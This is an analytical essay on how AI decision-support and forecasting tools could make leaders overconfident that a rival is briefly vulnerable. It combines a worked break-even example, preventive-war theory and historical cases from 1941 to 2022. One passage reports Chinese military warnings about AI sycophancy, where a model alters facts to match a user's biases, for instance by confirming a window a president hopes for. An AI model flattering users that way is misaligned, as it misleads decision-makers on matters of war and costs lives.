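# How AI Decision-Support Tools Can Make Leaders Overconfident That an Adversary Is Briefly Vulnerable

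## What a window of opportunity is and which AI tools assess one

In the study of war, a window of opportunity is a limited period in which a state believes it can attack an adversary on better terms than later. Governments have sometimes gone to war because of this belief. It is hard to check because it depends on guesses about how weak the adversary is today and how fast it will recover. Armed forces and intelligence services now use artificial intelligence for some of the work behind these guesses, including sorting sensor data, forecasting events and drafting assessments. These tools could make a leader more certain that an adversary is briefly weak than the evidence warrants.

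Suppose a president has been in dispute with a neighbouring state for two years. The neighbour is rearming, and the president's generals expect it to be the stronger of the two within three years. One morning the intelligence staff bring in a page from an AI system. It forecasts, with a probability attached, that the neighbour's air-defence network (the radars and missile batteries that protect its airfields and capital) will be down for ten days. The system has detected fewer radar emissions than usual, satellite images of radar vehicles at a repair depot, and a burst of orders for spare parts, and it has matched this pattern to a software changeover that the neighbour went through once before. The defence minister remarks that the network will be better than it was when it comes back. By lunchtime the group is discussing a war that nobody in the room had proposed before seeing the page.

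Leaders hear four claims in the one-sentence headline: the network is down now, it will stay down for ten days, it will work again afterwards, and attacking in the meantime would go better than attacking later or not at all. The sensors mostly provide evidence for the first claim. The second and third are forecasts about what the rival's engineers will do, and the fourth is a judgement about a whole war. A leader who hears all four stated with equal confidence may trust the fourth as much as the first, even though only the first is well supported.

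### Preventive, preemptive, strategic, tactical

For the rival, the same ten days are a window of vulnerability, a period when it is, or fears it is, temporarily weak.

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. If the president strikes because the generals expect to be outgunned in three years, the war is preventive, and the air-defence gap determines only when it starts. A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to strike. If the page had shown the rival fuelling missiles, the president would be weighing preemption. One situation can lead to the other. A rival that knows its radars are off, and suspects that the president knows too, has good reason to put its missile forces on alert, and outsiders can mistake that for preparation for an attack.

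The president's window is strategic because the decision is whether to start a war. A battery commander already at war faces a smaller, tactical window when an enemy launcher leaves its shelter for twenty minutes and the commander has to decide whether to hit it now. That decision depends on where the launcher is, and somebody can soon check the result by inspecting the wreck. A strategic window is harder to check because it depends on intentions, repair times, allies and what the enemy does after the first week, and a leader who lets it pass may never learn whether it was open.

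Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, similarly distinguish "AI on the battlefield" from "AI in the war-room". On the battlefield, AI helps to select and engage targets in a war that has already begun. In the war-room, it would inform a government's decision to begin one. They see two ways AI could enter the war-room. Automated defences could respond to a cyberattack, for example, with an act of war before any official had made a decision. Or decision-support systems could supply predictions and recommendations to people who still make the decision themselves, which is how the page reached the president.

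Targeting staffs collect facts such as radar outages every day, and such a fact easily becomes a strategic argument when someone takes it to senior leaders. Faster planning also changes what counts as a window. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe the 72-hour American cycle for planning air strikes. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between a headquarters' guidance and the strike. They argue that AI could shorten the cycle greatly. An attacker with a four-day cycle can't use a three-day gap in a rival's defences unless it has planned ahead. If the cycle fell to one day, the same gap would be a window, though nothing about the rival had changed.

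### Terms for machine advice

A decision-support system is software that analyses information, makes forecasts or recommends actions, while a person makes the decision. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees; developers now train them on large bodies of data instead of writing the rules by hand. The output depends on the user's role. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples, an air defender gets a list of possible airborne threats and the units that could intercept them, while a regional commander gets unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour, an assessment of the risk and suggestions for reducing or deterring it. The commander's output resembles the president's page.

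A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. It can summarise, forecast and advise in words, and it is usually the part of a decision-support system that people talk to.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities given to claims and how often those claims turn out to be true. It can't be judged from a single forecast. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only fifty, the forecaster is overconfident, because the stated probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify.

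Likelihood is how probable an event is, while analytic confidence is how good the evidence behind that estimate is. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. An analyst might also put the chance that a secretive government will replace its defence minister this year at 50 per cent, but only because they lack information. A leader should rely much more on the first estimate than on the second. Machine-learning tools add to the confusion because engineers also use "confidence" for the score that an image classifier attaches to its own output. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say those scores are often dubious, since a classifier can attach a high one to a wrong answer.

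### Data fusion and targeting

The best-documented tool is Maven Smart System, a platform from the American data company Palantir. It uses satellite images, other intelligence and information about friendly artillery units to identify possible targets. Once a person has approved the targets, Maven sends the target data and firing orders to the guns. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, a language model running inside Maven, helped planners sort the information and settle on targets and priorities during the American campaign against Iran.

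Maven has spread fast. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people there were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that a Pentagon official told a conference that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. A wider licence took effect on 1 October, and Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, describes the Marine Corps opening the system to more of its people.

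These figures come largely from officials who champion the system, and they measure use and speed, not whether anyone judged the enemy's strength correctly. Stanley himself came closer to that question when he said that the department had underestimated in the past how long wars would last, and that it was really good at tactical uses of AI but not yet at tying together the supply data for a fight of 90 or 180 days. The president's page has the same limit, because ten days without radar cover don't show what the war would look like on day 90.

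Another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, is closer to the invented case. Wood and colleagues say it takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Its models detect and track objects and search text for signs of intent. Palantir says it also alerts users when a condition they have set is met, and answers questions in plain language. An analyst could set such an alert for a fall in radar emissions. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it.

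### Warning and prediction

Warning tools make forecasts, and *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by an American and a British research group, sorts them into three groups by their output. Some use large datasets on many countries to produce a score for political instability, in some cases two years ahead. Others use polls and economic data to forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, over weeks or months. The third group combines imagery with social and traditional media to predict where something will happen, usually within a week or so, and is used for places such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait.

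They concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints with high accuracy. Wars are rare, so there is little data, and much depends on individuals whose choices may be impulsive or deliberately hidden. They expected the technology to change quickly, and it has, but better software does not provide more past wars to learn from. They also said analysts should treat a model's output as one more data point, not as finished intelligence.

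They do name two encouraging cases. One is Raven Sentry, a US military tool that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. That is a battlefield question, and the Taliban attacked often enough for a forecaster to learn from the misses. The other is Guardian, from the Californian company Rhombus Power. In The National (2023), its founder, Anshu Roy, explained how it worked before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He said it used years of data, including local business transactions near Russian bases, to find places where activity had departed from the usual pattern. It then identified important people there and what they were buying. According to Fortune (2024), Guardian forecast the invasion four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty.

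That is an impressive hit, but judging how reliable Guardian's 80 per cent figure is would also require its other forecasts, especially any invasions it predicted that never happened. The National also found that researchers were much more confident about where conflict will break out than about when, and a window of opportunity is a claim about timing. Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who advises Rhombus, told the newspaper that clear indicators put decision-makers in a harder position because "they can't dodge it". He was speaking in favour of early warning, but a president would face the same pressure if the indicators were clear and wrong.

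Raven Sentry and Guardian are both tools for predicting enemy attacks. The president's page instead assesses whether the enemy is vulnerable to attack, and there are few public descriptions of tools built for that.

### Language models that draft assessments

The closest public evidence of an AI tool that assesses windows of opportunity is the marketing for Defense Llama, which Scale AI, an American company, adapted from Meta's Llama 3 model. Erskine and Miller quote the promise that the product will help with planning operations and "understanding adversary vulnerabilities". In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic agreed to supply Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies, promising better intelligence analysis and help for officials in their decisions.

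A language model takes a question in ordinary words, along with whatever reports, transcripts and databases the user connects to it. It responds in prose, with a summary, a draft assessment, or a list of courses of action and reasons for each. The four claims in the president's headline can merge into one in prose, because a guess and a measurement look alike in a fluent sentence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would limit language models to narrow jobs where they are less likely to invent details, such as preparing versions of a document that allies may read.

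### What is known of Chinese systems

Evidence on China comes mostly from what its armed forces publish and try to buy. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the official military newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*. The newspaper describes machines that turn sensor data into draft options, while a human commander decides. The number of articles stressing the commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. As Lim acknowledges, these keyword counts show what the institution is willing to endorse, not what its officers do.

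An article by a Chinese major general goes further, according to Sizov's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The general wants big-data analysis to display the battle in real time, algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions as events unfold. The purchasing records are more modest. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a US congressional report found that in January 2026 the Chinese military sought servers on which developers could work with two Chinese language models, Qwen and DeepSeek. The servers were meant for an "intelligent command information system". The request is evidence of intent, but it does not show that a working system has reached any commander.

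Chinese military writers have also described a way such tools could mislead. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the same newspaper called AI models' altering of facts to match their users' biases a severe threat. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they appear to believe or want. A sycophantic model might tell a president who already hoped for a window that one existed.

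### How little of this concerns the decision to start a war

The public record on targeting includes user numbers, strike counts and a comparison of staff sizes. There is far less on the decision to go to war: reported trials of tools that predict an enemy's attacks, some companies' promises, and an argument about future developments. Even *Beyond Targeting* extends only to ammunition supply and the scheduling of air sorties. It excludes the stage at which commanders set their objectives and leaves higher-level decisions to later papers.

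Erskine and Miller think the direct use of AI in decisions for war is "imminent and inevitable". Courts, hospitals and airlines already rely on similar software, states fear falling behind their rivals, and technology companies now sell to defence ministries. These are good reasons to expect direct use, but they don't show that it is happening, and Erskine and Miller themselves call the proposal speculative. Their claim that AI already contributes indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence, is better supported. That indirect role is enough for an AI-produced estimate to reach a president, even if no one uses AI in the cabinet room.

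Diplomats, too, have focused mostly on the battlefield. The American-led declaration on military AI of 2023, which 51 countries signed, dealt with weapons. A non-binding text from a 2024 summit in Seoul, which 61 states supported, also listed miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. The lack of public examples is weak evidence that no leader has yet received an AI assessment of a window of opportunity, because governments deliberate about war in secret.

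## The arithmetic of striking now or waiting

Suppose there is an 85 per cent chance that the neighbour's air-defence network is down, as the president's page shows. For an attack to succeed, the air force must also exploit the gap before the neighbour's engineers close it, the neighbour must be unable to retaliate effectively, and the campaign must achieve the president's war aims. Suppose these three conditions have probabilities of 80, 75 and 70 per cent, each assuming that everything before it has gone right.

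| Link in the chain | Probability, given the links before it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The network is down | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The attacker can exploit the gap before repair | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| The neighbour can't retaliate effectively | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| The attack achieves the war aim | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The chance that all four hold is about 0.36. None of the four figures is discouraging on its own, and the briefing may contain only the 85 per cent. A president who applies that figure for the radars to the whole war will think the odds are more than twice as good as they are.

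Each estimate has to assume that the earlier links hold, because the links affect one another. If officers put the chance of achieving the war aim at 0.70 while imagining different conditions, such as a war in which the neighbour had already retaliated, their figure doesn't belong in this product. The calculation also slightly understates the chance of success, because it counts every broken link as a lost war. The attack might succeed even if the network turned out to be working. If it had a one-in-ten chance whenever a link broke, the total would rise from 0.36 to about 0.42.

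Retaliation is much harder to estimate than a radar outage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about AI that could match people at most tasks, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even such AI would not give a state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in one strike. The attacker could never test the plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its routines at random or keep other means of delivery. A neighbour without nuclear weapons has some of the same options, so the 0.75 is largely a guess, however good the radar data are.

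### The break-even probability

Whether 0.36 is good enough depends on what the president stands to gain and lose. Let success be worth 100, failure −150 and waiting −10. Waiting has a negative value because the generals expect the neighbour to grow stronger. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real crisis, and another president would choose others.

If p is the chance of success, attacking is worth

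100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150

Attacking is better than waiting when 250p − 150 is greater than −10, that is, when p is above 0.56. At 0.36, an attack is worth about −61, far worse than waiting. A president who mistook the 85 per cent for the chance of winning would value the attack at more than +60.

Suppose an adviser then tells the president that the window is closing for good. The adviser says that the network will come back better, that the neighbour won't need another software changeover for years, and that by then it will be strong enough to dictate terms. The president now values waiting at −80. The break-even point falls to 0.28, so the same estimate of 0.36 is now high enough to favour attack. The estimates of the radars, the missiles and the campaign haven't changed. The war is still more likely to fail than to succeed, and the president still expects to lose by it, but expects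 to lose more by waiting.

The statement in the four-claim headline that the network would work again afterwards seemed almost incidental. It is not one of the four links in the chain, but it can determine whether striking now is better than waiting because it affects the value of waiting. Each ten-point drop in that value lowers the break-even probability by four percentage points.

A tool can therefore push a leader towards war by exaggerating how weak the adversary is now, or how soon and how permanently that weakness will end. The errors needn't be large. If each of the four probabilities were ten points too high, the product would be 0.58 instead of 0.36, which is enough to favour attack even when the loss from waiting is only 10. Overconfidence about the radar outage alone could not do this if the president kept the other three probabilities in mind, because the product would be only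 0.42 even if the outage were certain.

Exaggerating how soon the window will close is probably the easier mistake to make. Suppose the president thinks waiting is worth −80 if this is the last window and −10 if it isn't. With a 0.36 chance of success, attacking becomes the better choice once the president is more than about 73 per cent sure this is the last window. A single wrong forecast can push the president past that threshold, and nobody can check the forecast before the decision because it concerns events years away.

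The harm from a failed strike matters as much as either of these. If the neighbour had nuclear weapons and failure were worth −1,000, the president would need a success probability of 0.84 to justify striking, even if waiting were worth −80. A briefing that covers only the adversary's weakness leaves the leader to guess how bad failure would be.

### Windows and the commitment problem

Political scientists have studied for decades why a closing window of opportunity might lead to war. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, notes for his course at MIT, Van Evera describes how a state behaves when it expects to decline. It would rather fight now than later, so it takes more risks in a dispute. It also distrusts the rising state's promises and hurries its diplomacy to get a result before its strength fades. He also says that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality".

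If that is right, a leader should start out doubtful about any report of a window. Van Evera's book *Causes of War* supports the claim with studies of both world wars, the Korean War and the 1967 Middle East war. Those cases are good evidence that leaders can imagine or exaggerate a window and act on it, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because a study of wars leaves out leaders who saw a false window but didn't go to war.

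War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division should leave each of them better off than fighting, and the neighbour, which is weak for the moment, has every reason to offer the president one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) attributed the failure to reach such a deal to a commitment problem, and most later work builds on his answer. Both states might prefer a deal to war, but the neighbour will have a reason to break it once it is stronger, and no authority above the two states can make it keep the deal.

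Fearon's model shows when the problem is bad enough to cause a war. Two states divide something of value in every period, which can stand for a year. The neighbour's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and rises to p₂ from next year on. The president's state would pay a cost c for fighting, and it gives next year a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, compared with this year. From next year the neighbour will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war, and its new strength will let it demand more. The most it can do to prevent an attack now is to hand over everything at stake this year. Even that is too little when

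δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In this model, attacking is rational for a declining state when the power it expects to lose is large compared with the cost of war. The state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, used a version that is easier to put numbers into. In it, war destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are fighting over, and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers war when

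Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the neighbour's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points before attacking makes sense. If war would destroy half, no rise is large enough. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) similarly concludes that the declining state will attack unless fighting would be destructive enough.

Powell found that the shift in power has to be both large and rapid. If the shift is slow, the weaker state has time to make concessions while it is still weak, but if it is fast, most of the concessions would come due when the state no longer needs to keep its promise. The shift at the end of the president's ten-day outage is rapid, but it may not be large. In the example with a fifth of the stake at risk, the staff would have to show that the network's return raises the neighbour's chance of winning the whole war by more than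 25 percentage points, and they can't show that with a forecast of radar repairs.

Negotiation is harder still because the president can't mention the outage. Fearon points out that a state may lose a military advantage by revealing it to get a better deal. If the president's envoys tell the neighbour they know its radars are off, the neighbour will move its missiles, speed up the repairs or call its allies.

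More accurate tools would not remove this motive for war, because in Fearon's model the declining state attacks even though both states agree exactly on their relative strength. The rising state can sometimes prevent the attack by limiting its new strength. The neighbour could, for instance, leave some of its new batteries in storage under inspection. Fearon also doubts that fear of decline often causes a war by itself. He thinks that before the First World War it made German leaders more willing to take risks that arose for other reasons.

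Accurate assessments matter more when one side can hide its growing strength. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which governments choose, not from economic growth. If a rival can see the investment clearly, the threat of preventive war deters the build-up and peace holds. But a government that can hide its investment may be tempted to build up in secret and reveal the result only once it is complete. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

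On this argument, a tool that reliably revealed the neighbour's rearmament could make war less likely. But if a tool often raises alarms that nobody can confirm, the president still has to act on suspicion, even though the tool assigns that suspicion a percentage.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that a government could attack first because it fears its rival is about to gain a decisive capability, even if that capability is a technical fantasy. Likewise, the −80 in the president's calculation lowers the break-even point if the president believes it, whether or not it is true.

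### The value of waiting for more information

A leader who waits until Thursday can decide again then with better information, but an attack on Monday can't be undone. The calculation so far leaves this out because it treats waiting as a single choice with a fixed value.

Economists call the gain from such a delay quasi-option value. The OECD guide *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with a forest that could become farmland. If the forest turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic material, keeping it brings 320 and clearing it later brings 140. If it doesn't, keeping it brings 60 and clearing it later still brings 140. An owner who waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. Clearing it today gives up that choice, and a fair calculation should count the loss as a cost of clearing.

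The same reasoning applies to the president who believes the window is closing for good. Suppose three more days of surveillance would settle whether the network is really down, and the delay would do no harm. Attacking at once is worth about −61. If the president waits, there is an 85 per cent chance that surveillance will confirm the outage, in which case the attack has a 0.42 chance of success and is worth −45. There is a 15 per cent chance that surveillance will show the network is still working, in which case the president calls off the attack and accepts the −80. The average is about −50, so waiting three days gains the president about ten points, even though the adviser has said there is no time to lose.

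That gain disappears if the delay uses up too much of the window. In the chain, the attacker has a 0.80 chance of exploiting the gap before repair. If a three-day delay would cut that chance below about 0.71, a president who believes waiting is worth −80 does better to attack at once. The forecast of how long the outage will last therefore determines whether there is time to check the outage itself. Van Evera's point about hurried diplomacy applies to intelligence too. A false report that the window is about to close makes attacking look better and leaves the staff less time to find the mistake.

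Waiting also has no value if nothing the leader could learn would change the decision. The president who puts the loss from waiting at only 10 needs a 0.56 chance of success to attack. Confirming the outage would raise the estimated chance to only 0.42, so this president would not attack whatever the surveillance showed. Ruling out retaliation as well would raise it to 0.56, the break-even point. More radar data would improve the estimate that is already the strongest of the four, but it would not reduce the important doubts. The OECD guide notes that waiting gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved, which may be true of a rival's willingness to fight on.

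Finally, a rival may act first. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000) considers two firms racing for one patent. Uncertainty gives each firm a reason to wait, but the fear that the other will win the race seems to cancel it. This is usually a poor comparison for a preventive war, though a president might reason in the same way and attack before the neighbour does. A neighbour that expects to be stronger in three years has good reason to avoid a war today. It might still strike first if it believed that it was about to be attacked, and preparations to use the window could lead it to believe this.

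### What the calculation leaves out

The arithmetic treats each state as one person who bears all the losses, but real leaders bear only some of them. Powell describes a governing faction that chooses war because victory would improve its chance of staying in power, although both countries as a whole would do better under a peaceful settlement. Waiting might mean a loss of 10 for the president's country but 80 for the president, who faces an election in the spring. A decision-support system could estimate every military probability correctly and still not show whose losses the president was counting.

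Leaders also misjudge evidence in ways the formulas don't allow for. If a supposedly weak neighbour refuses to give in, it may be stronger than it looks, and a rational leader would lower the estimated chance of victory. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case in which a leader had reasoned like this during a crisis, though leaders often revised their view of how willing the other side was to fight. So even a president who started with the correct estimate of 0.36 might keep it after the neighbour's refusal gave good reason to lower it.

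The president also has options besides attacking and waiting, such as buying more air defences, looking for allies or offering the neighbour a treaty with inspections. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* adds trade barriers to the standard model. These barriers make both countries poorer but leave less to fight over, which may weaken the declining state's reason to attack. If the AI system's page compares an attack only with doing nothing, the president may never consider a better option.

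The payoffs have no separate entry for the people an attack would kill or for the law. The United Nations Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. The president's reasons for attacking, that the neighbour's radars are off and that it will be stronger in three years, meet neither condition. A government that accepts the Charter as binding would therefore rule out the attack whatever the odds, and would have no use for a break-even probability.

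## How leaders judged such windows in past wars

Before trusting a report that a rival is briefly weak, a leader could ask for the base rate, meaning how often such an event has happened in comparable past cases. Scholars have counted fairly carefully how often states that start wars win them. They have no similar count of windows of weakness, because a leader who sees one and does nothing may leave no record of it.

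### How often leaders attack when they see a window

Lebow's *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984) concludes that they seldom do. Germany before the First World War shows why the question is hard. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so France could expect little help from its main ally. Germany would never have a better moment to attack France, but it stayed at peace. It went to war nine years later, when Russia had largely recovered and German generals feared that Russian rearmament would be complete by 1917. Leaders may be more likely to act when a window is closing than when it is wide open. That fits the logic that waiting is worth less as the odds get worse, though one country's history can't prove it.

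Preemptive wars are very rare. Betts (2003) reports in *Striking First* that the political scientist Dan Reiter, writing in 1995, found three in a century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. Betts thinks the fear behind the Chinese decision was mistaken, since American forces would almost certainly not have gone on into China. Preventive wars are common by comparison, at least if one accepts the attackers' own reasons. But attackers nearly always call their wars defensive and victims nearly always call them aggression, so any count of preventive wars depends on whose account one believes.

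Betts also examined first strikes that governments considered but did not make. In the early 1950s the American navy secretary, a senator and an air force general all argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and officials studied the idea early in the Eisenhower administration. Stalin died within a few years. The case people cite most often in favor of preventive war is the Rhineland in 1936, when France let Hitler move troops into a zone where the Versailles treaty banned them. Betts calls this the best example imaginable for preventive war, but he points out that nobody in 1936 thought another world war was inevitable. He found no past preventive war that was clearly right to fight. His cases are not a representative sample, and nobody can know how a strike on Moscow or Cologne would have ended.

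### How often the state that starts a war wins it

The most useful figures come from Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?*, which examined whether the initiator won in each of the 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991 with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Two earlier studies found much higher win rates for initiators. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found in 1981 that initiators had won 42 of 58 wars. Wang and Ray's 1994 study covered only wars involving great powers, going back to 1495.

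| Who counted | Wars | Share won by the initiator |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita | 58 wars, 1815–1974 | 72% |
| Wang and Ray | Great-power wars of the 19th century | 74% |
| Wang and Ray | Great-power wars of the 20th century | 67% |
| Lindley and Schildkraut | 32 wars, 1815–1900 | 73% |
| Lindley and Schildkraut | 47 wars, 1901–1991 | 43% |
| Lindley and Schildkraut | 23 of those 47, 1946–1991 | 33% |

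Much of the disagreement is about which state started each war. One database counts the state that made the first attack in strength as the initiator, while another counts the state that took the first military action of any kind. They differ on 22 of the 79 wars. The second rule makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut mostly chose the state that wanted to overturn the existing order. Initiators won between 38 and 53 per cent of the wars after 1900, depending on the rule. Under every rule, they won a smaller share of wars in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

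Initiators won 33 per cent of wars since 1945 and lost 39 per cent, and the rest were draws or had no clear result. The 33 per cent figure is based on only seven or eight victories in 23 wars, depending on the database. If those wars were a random sample, the count would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

Relative military strength was a weak predictor of whether the initiator won. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62 per cent of their wars, and the others won about half. Those with an advantage of less than three to one did slightly worse than initiators that were weaker than their targets. Part of the reason may be that badly outmatched states often give in without fighting, which keeps the attacker's easiest victories out of the record. Still, knowing relative strength, the factor intelligence agencies measure best,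 would have improved a forecast only a little.

Losing more often does not necessarily mean that leaders miscalculate more, because a state can reasonably attack on poor odds if waiting looks worse. The invented president would have attacked with a 0.36 chance of success, and a state that always attacked on accurate odds like those would lose or draw almost two wars in three. Lindley and Schildkraut treat a win as a sign of sound calculation and a loss as a sign of error, but they also discuss Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973, which Anwar Sadat may have launched to bring about negotiations, knowing that he could not win on the battlefield. To show overconfidence, one would need the probabilities that leaders had in mind, and leaders have rarely written them down.

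Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, tried to judge leaders' reasoning as well as the results. He examined 88 uses of force between states since 1945, including what governments called interventions, and found serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. In an earlier set of wars going back to 1648, the states that started the wars won about half of them militarily but achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. A leader who relies on an estimate of military success may therefore overestimate the chance of achieving a political goal. Lebow knew how the cases had ended when he coded them, and it is easy to find a miscalculation in a war that went badly. His claim that leaders often ignored necessary information that was available is easier to check case by case.

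### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders had good reason to think a window was open. Germany had overrun France and the Netherlands and was fighting Britain, so the European colonies in South-East Asia, with their oil, rubber and tin, had few defenders. The American Pacific Fleet was based in Hawaii, within reach of Japanese aircraft carriers.

Japanese leaders also had reason to think the window was closing. The United States supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil and cut it off in the summer of 1941, leaving Japan with reserves for two years at most. Congress had voted in 1940 to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the size of the American fleet in late 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944.

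Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned the prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what came after. In the summer of 1941, young officials and officers at a government institute formed a mock cabinet, played out a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. They presented the result to the real cabinet in late August. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, replied that wars don't follow plans, and that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1905 either.

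The early steps of Japan's plan succeeded. The American fleet at Hawaii was exposed, the surprise attack worked, and for about six months the Americans could do little in return while Japan took most of South-East Asia. But Japan failed to achieve its war aim, which required the Americans to accept these conquests in a negotiated peace. The attack on Pearl Harbor made them much less willing to do that, so success in one step of the plan lowered the chance of success in another.

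Historians still argue about how irrational Japan's decision to go to war was. Lindley and Schildkraut contrast Saburo Ienaga, who blamed militaristic nationalism, with Scott Sagan, who thought Japan had weighed its choices and picked war. Both could be partly right. If the choice was between fighting now and running out of oil, fighting was not absurd. But Japan could probably have regained its oil supply by withdrawing from China, and its leaders had ruled that out before comparing their options.

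### Israel in 1967 and Iraq in 1980

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves but could not keep them in uniform for long, because they were also its workforce. The Israeli air force had found a weakness that was narrow and easy to check. Egyptian aircraft stood in the open at known bases, and Israeli pilots had rehearsed attacking them.

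In late May 1967 the Israeli cabinet split evenly over whether to strike and decided to wait. The former prime minister David Ben-Gurion told the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, that by mobilising he had put the country in grave danger. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force in one morning, and the war was over in six days. Every link in the case for striking proved correct, including the one about retaliation, and the extra week of diplomacy had not closed the window.

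Betts considers Israel's 1967 attack the one clearly justified preemptive attack, with evidence of Arab preparations "as good as such evidence ever gets". But American intelligence had told President Lyndon Johnson that Israel would win even if its neighbours struck first, which suggests that waiting was less dangerous than Israeli leaders feared. Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet just before the war, also said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Egypt was about to attack. The forecast of military success was right, but it remains unclear whether Israel needed to act on it.

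Thirteen years later Saddam Hussein opened his war on Iran with an air raid modelled on the Israeli one. Iran looked weaker than Egypt had. Its revolutionary government had executed or dismissed thousands of officers, its American-made aircraft lacked spare parts, and it had few allies because it was holding American diplomats hostage. Iraqi military intelligence reported in the summer of 1980 that Iran could not defend itself on a large scale. Saddam feared that the revolution would spread to Iraq's own Shia majority, and he wanted to regain full control of a border waterway that he had agreed to share in 1975, before Iran recovered its strength. Hardly anyone could safely object, since a year earlier he had ordered the execution of leading members of his own party.

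The purges and shortages had weakened Iran's military, as Iraq believed, but Iraq's attempt to exploit that weakness began to fail within hours. Iranian aircraft were in hardened shelters, Iraqi bombs did little damage to them, and the next day Iran sent well over a hundred aircraft against Iraq. The invasion also gave a divided country a reason to unite behind its new rulers. By 1982 Iran had driven the Iraqis out. Iran then made the same mistake, invading Iraq in the expectation that the Shia there would revolt and Saddam would fall. The war ended in 1988 close to the border where it had begun, after hundreds of thousands of deaths.

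### Russia in 2022

Russia's leaders expected to take Kyiv within days. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had poor approval ratings, and the Western allies had just left Afghanistan in disorder. Vladimir Putin argued that NATO was turning Ukraine into a military outpost and that Russia would face a greater danger if it let this go on.

Opinion polls accurately showed Ukrainians' distrust of their politicians, which made the government look brittle. But in a Ukrainian poll from December 2021, about half of respondents also said they would resist a Russian invasion, and a third said they would do so with weapons. Distrust of politicians gave Moscow little evidence of what people would do under attack.

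Some Russians said this at the time. Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, wrote in a military newspaper three weeks before the invasion that the war would not be easy and that Ukrainians would not welcome the Russian army. Dissent was harder inside the government. At a televised meeting on 21 February, the head of foreign intelligence suggested giving the West a last chance to negotiate, and Putin pressed him until he agreed with Putin's position.

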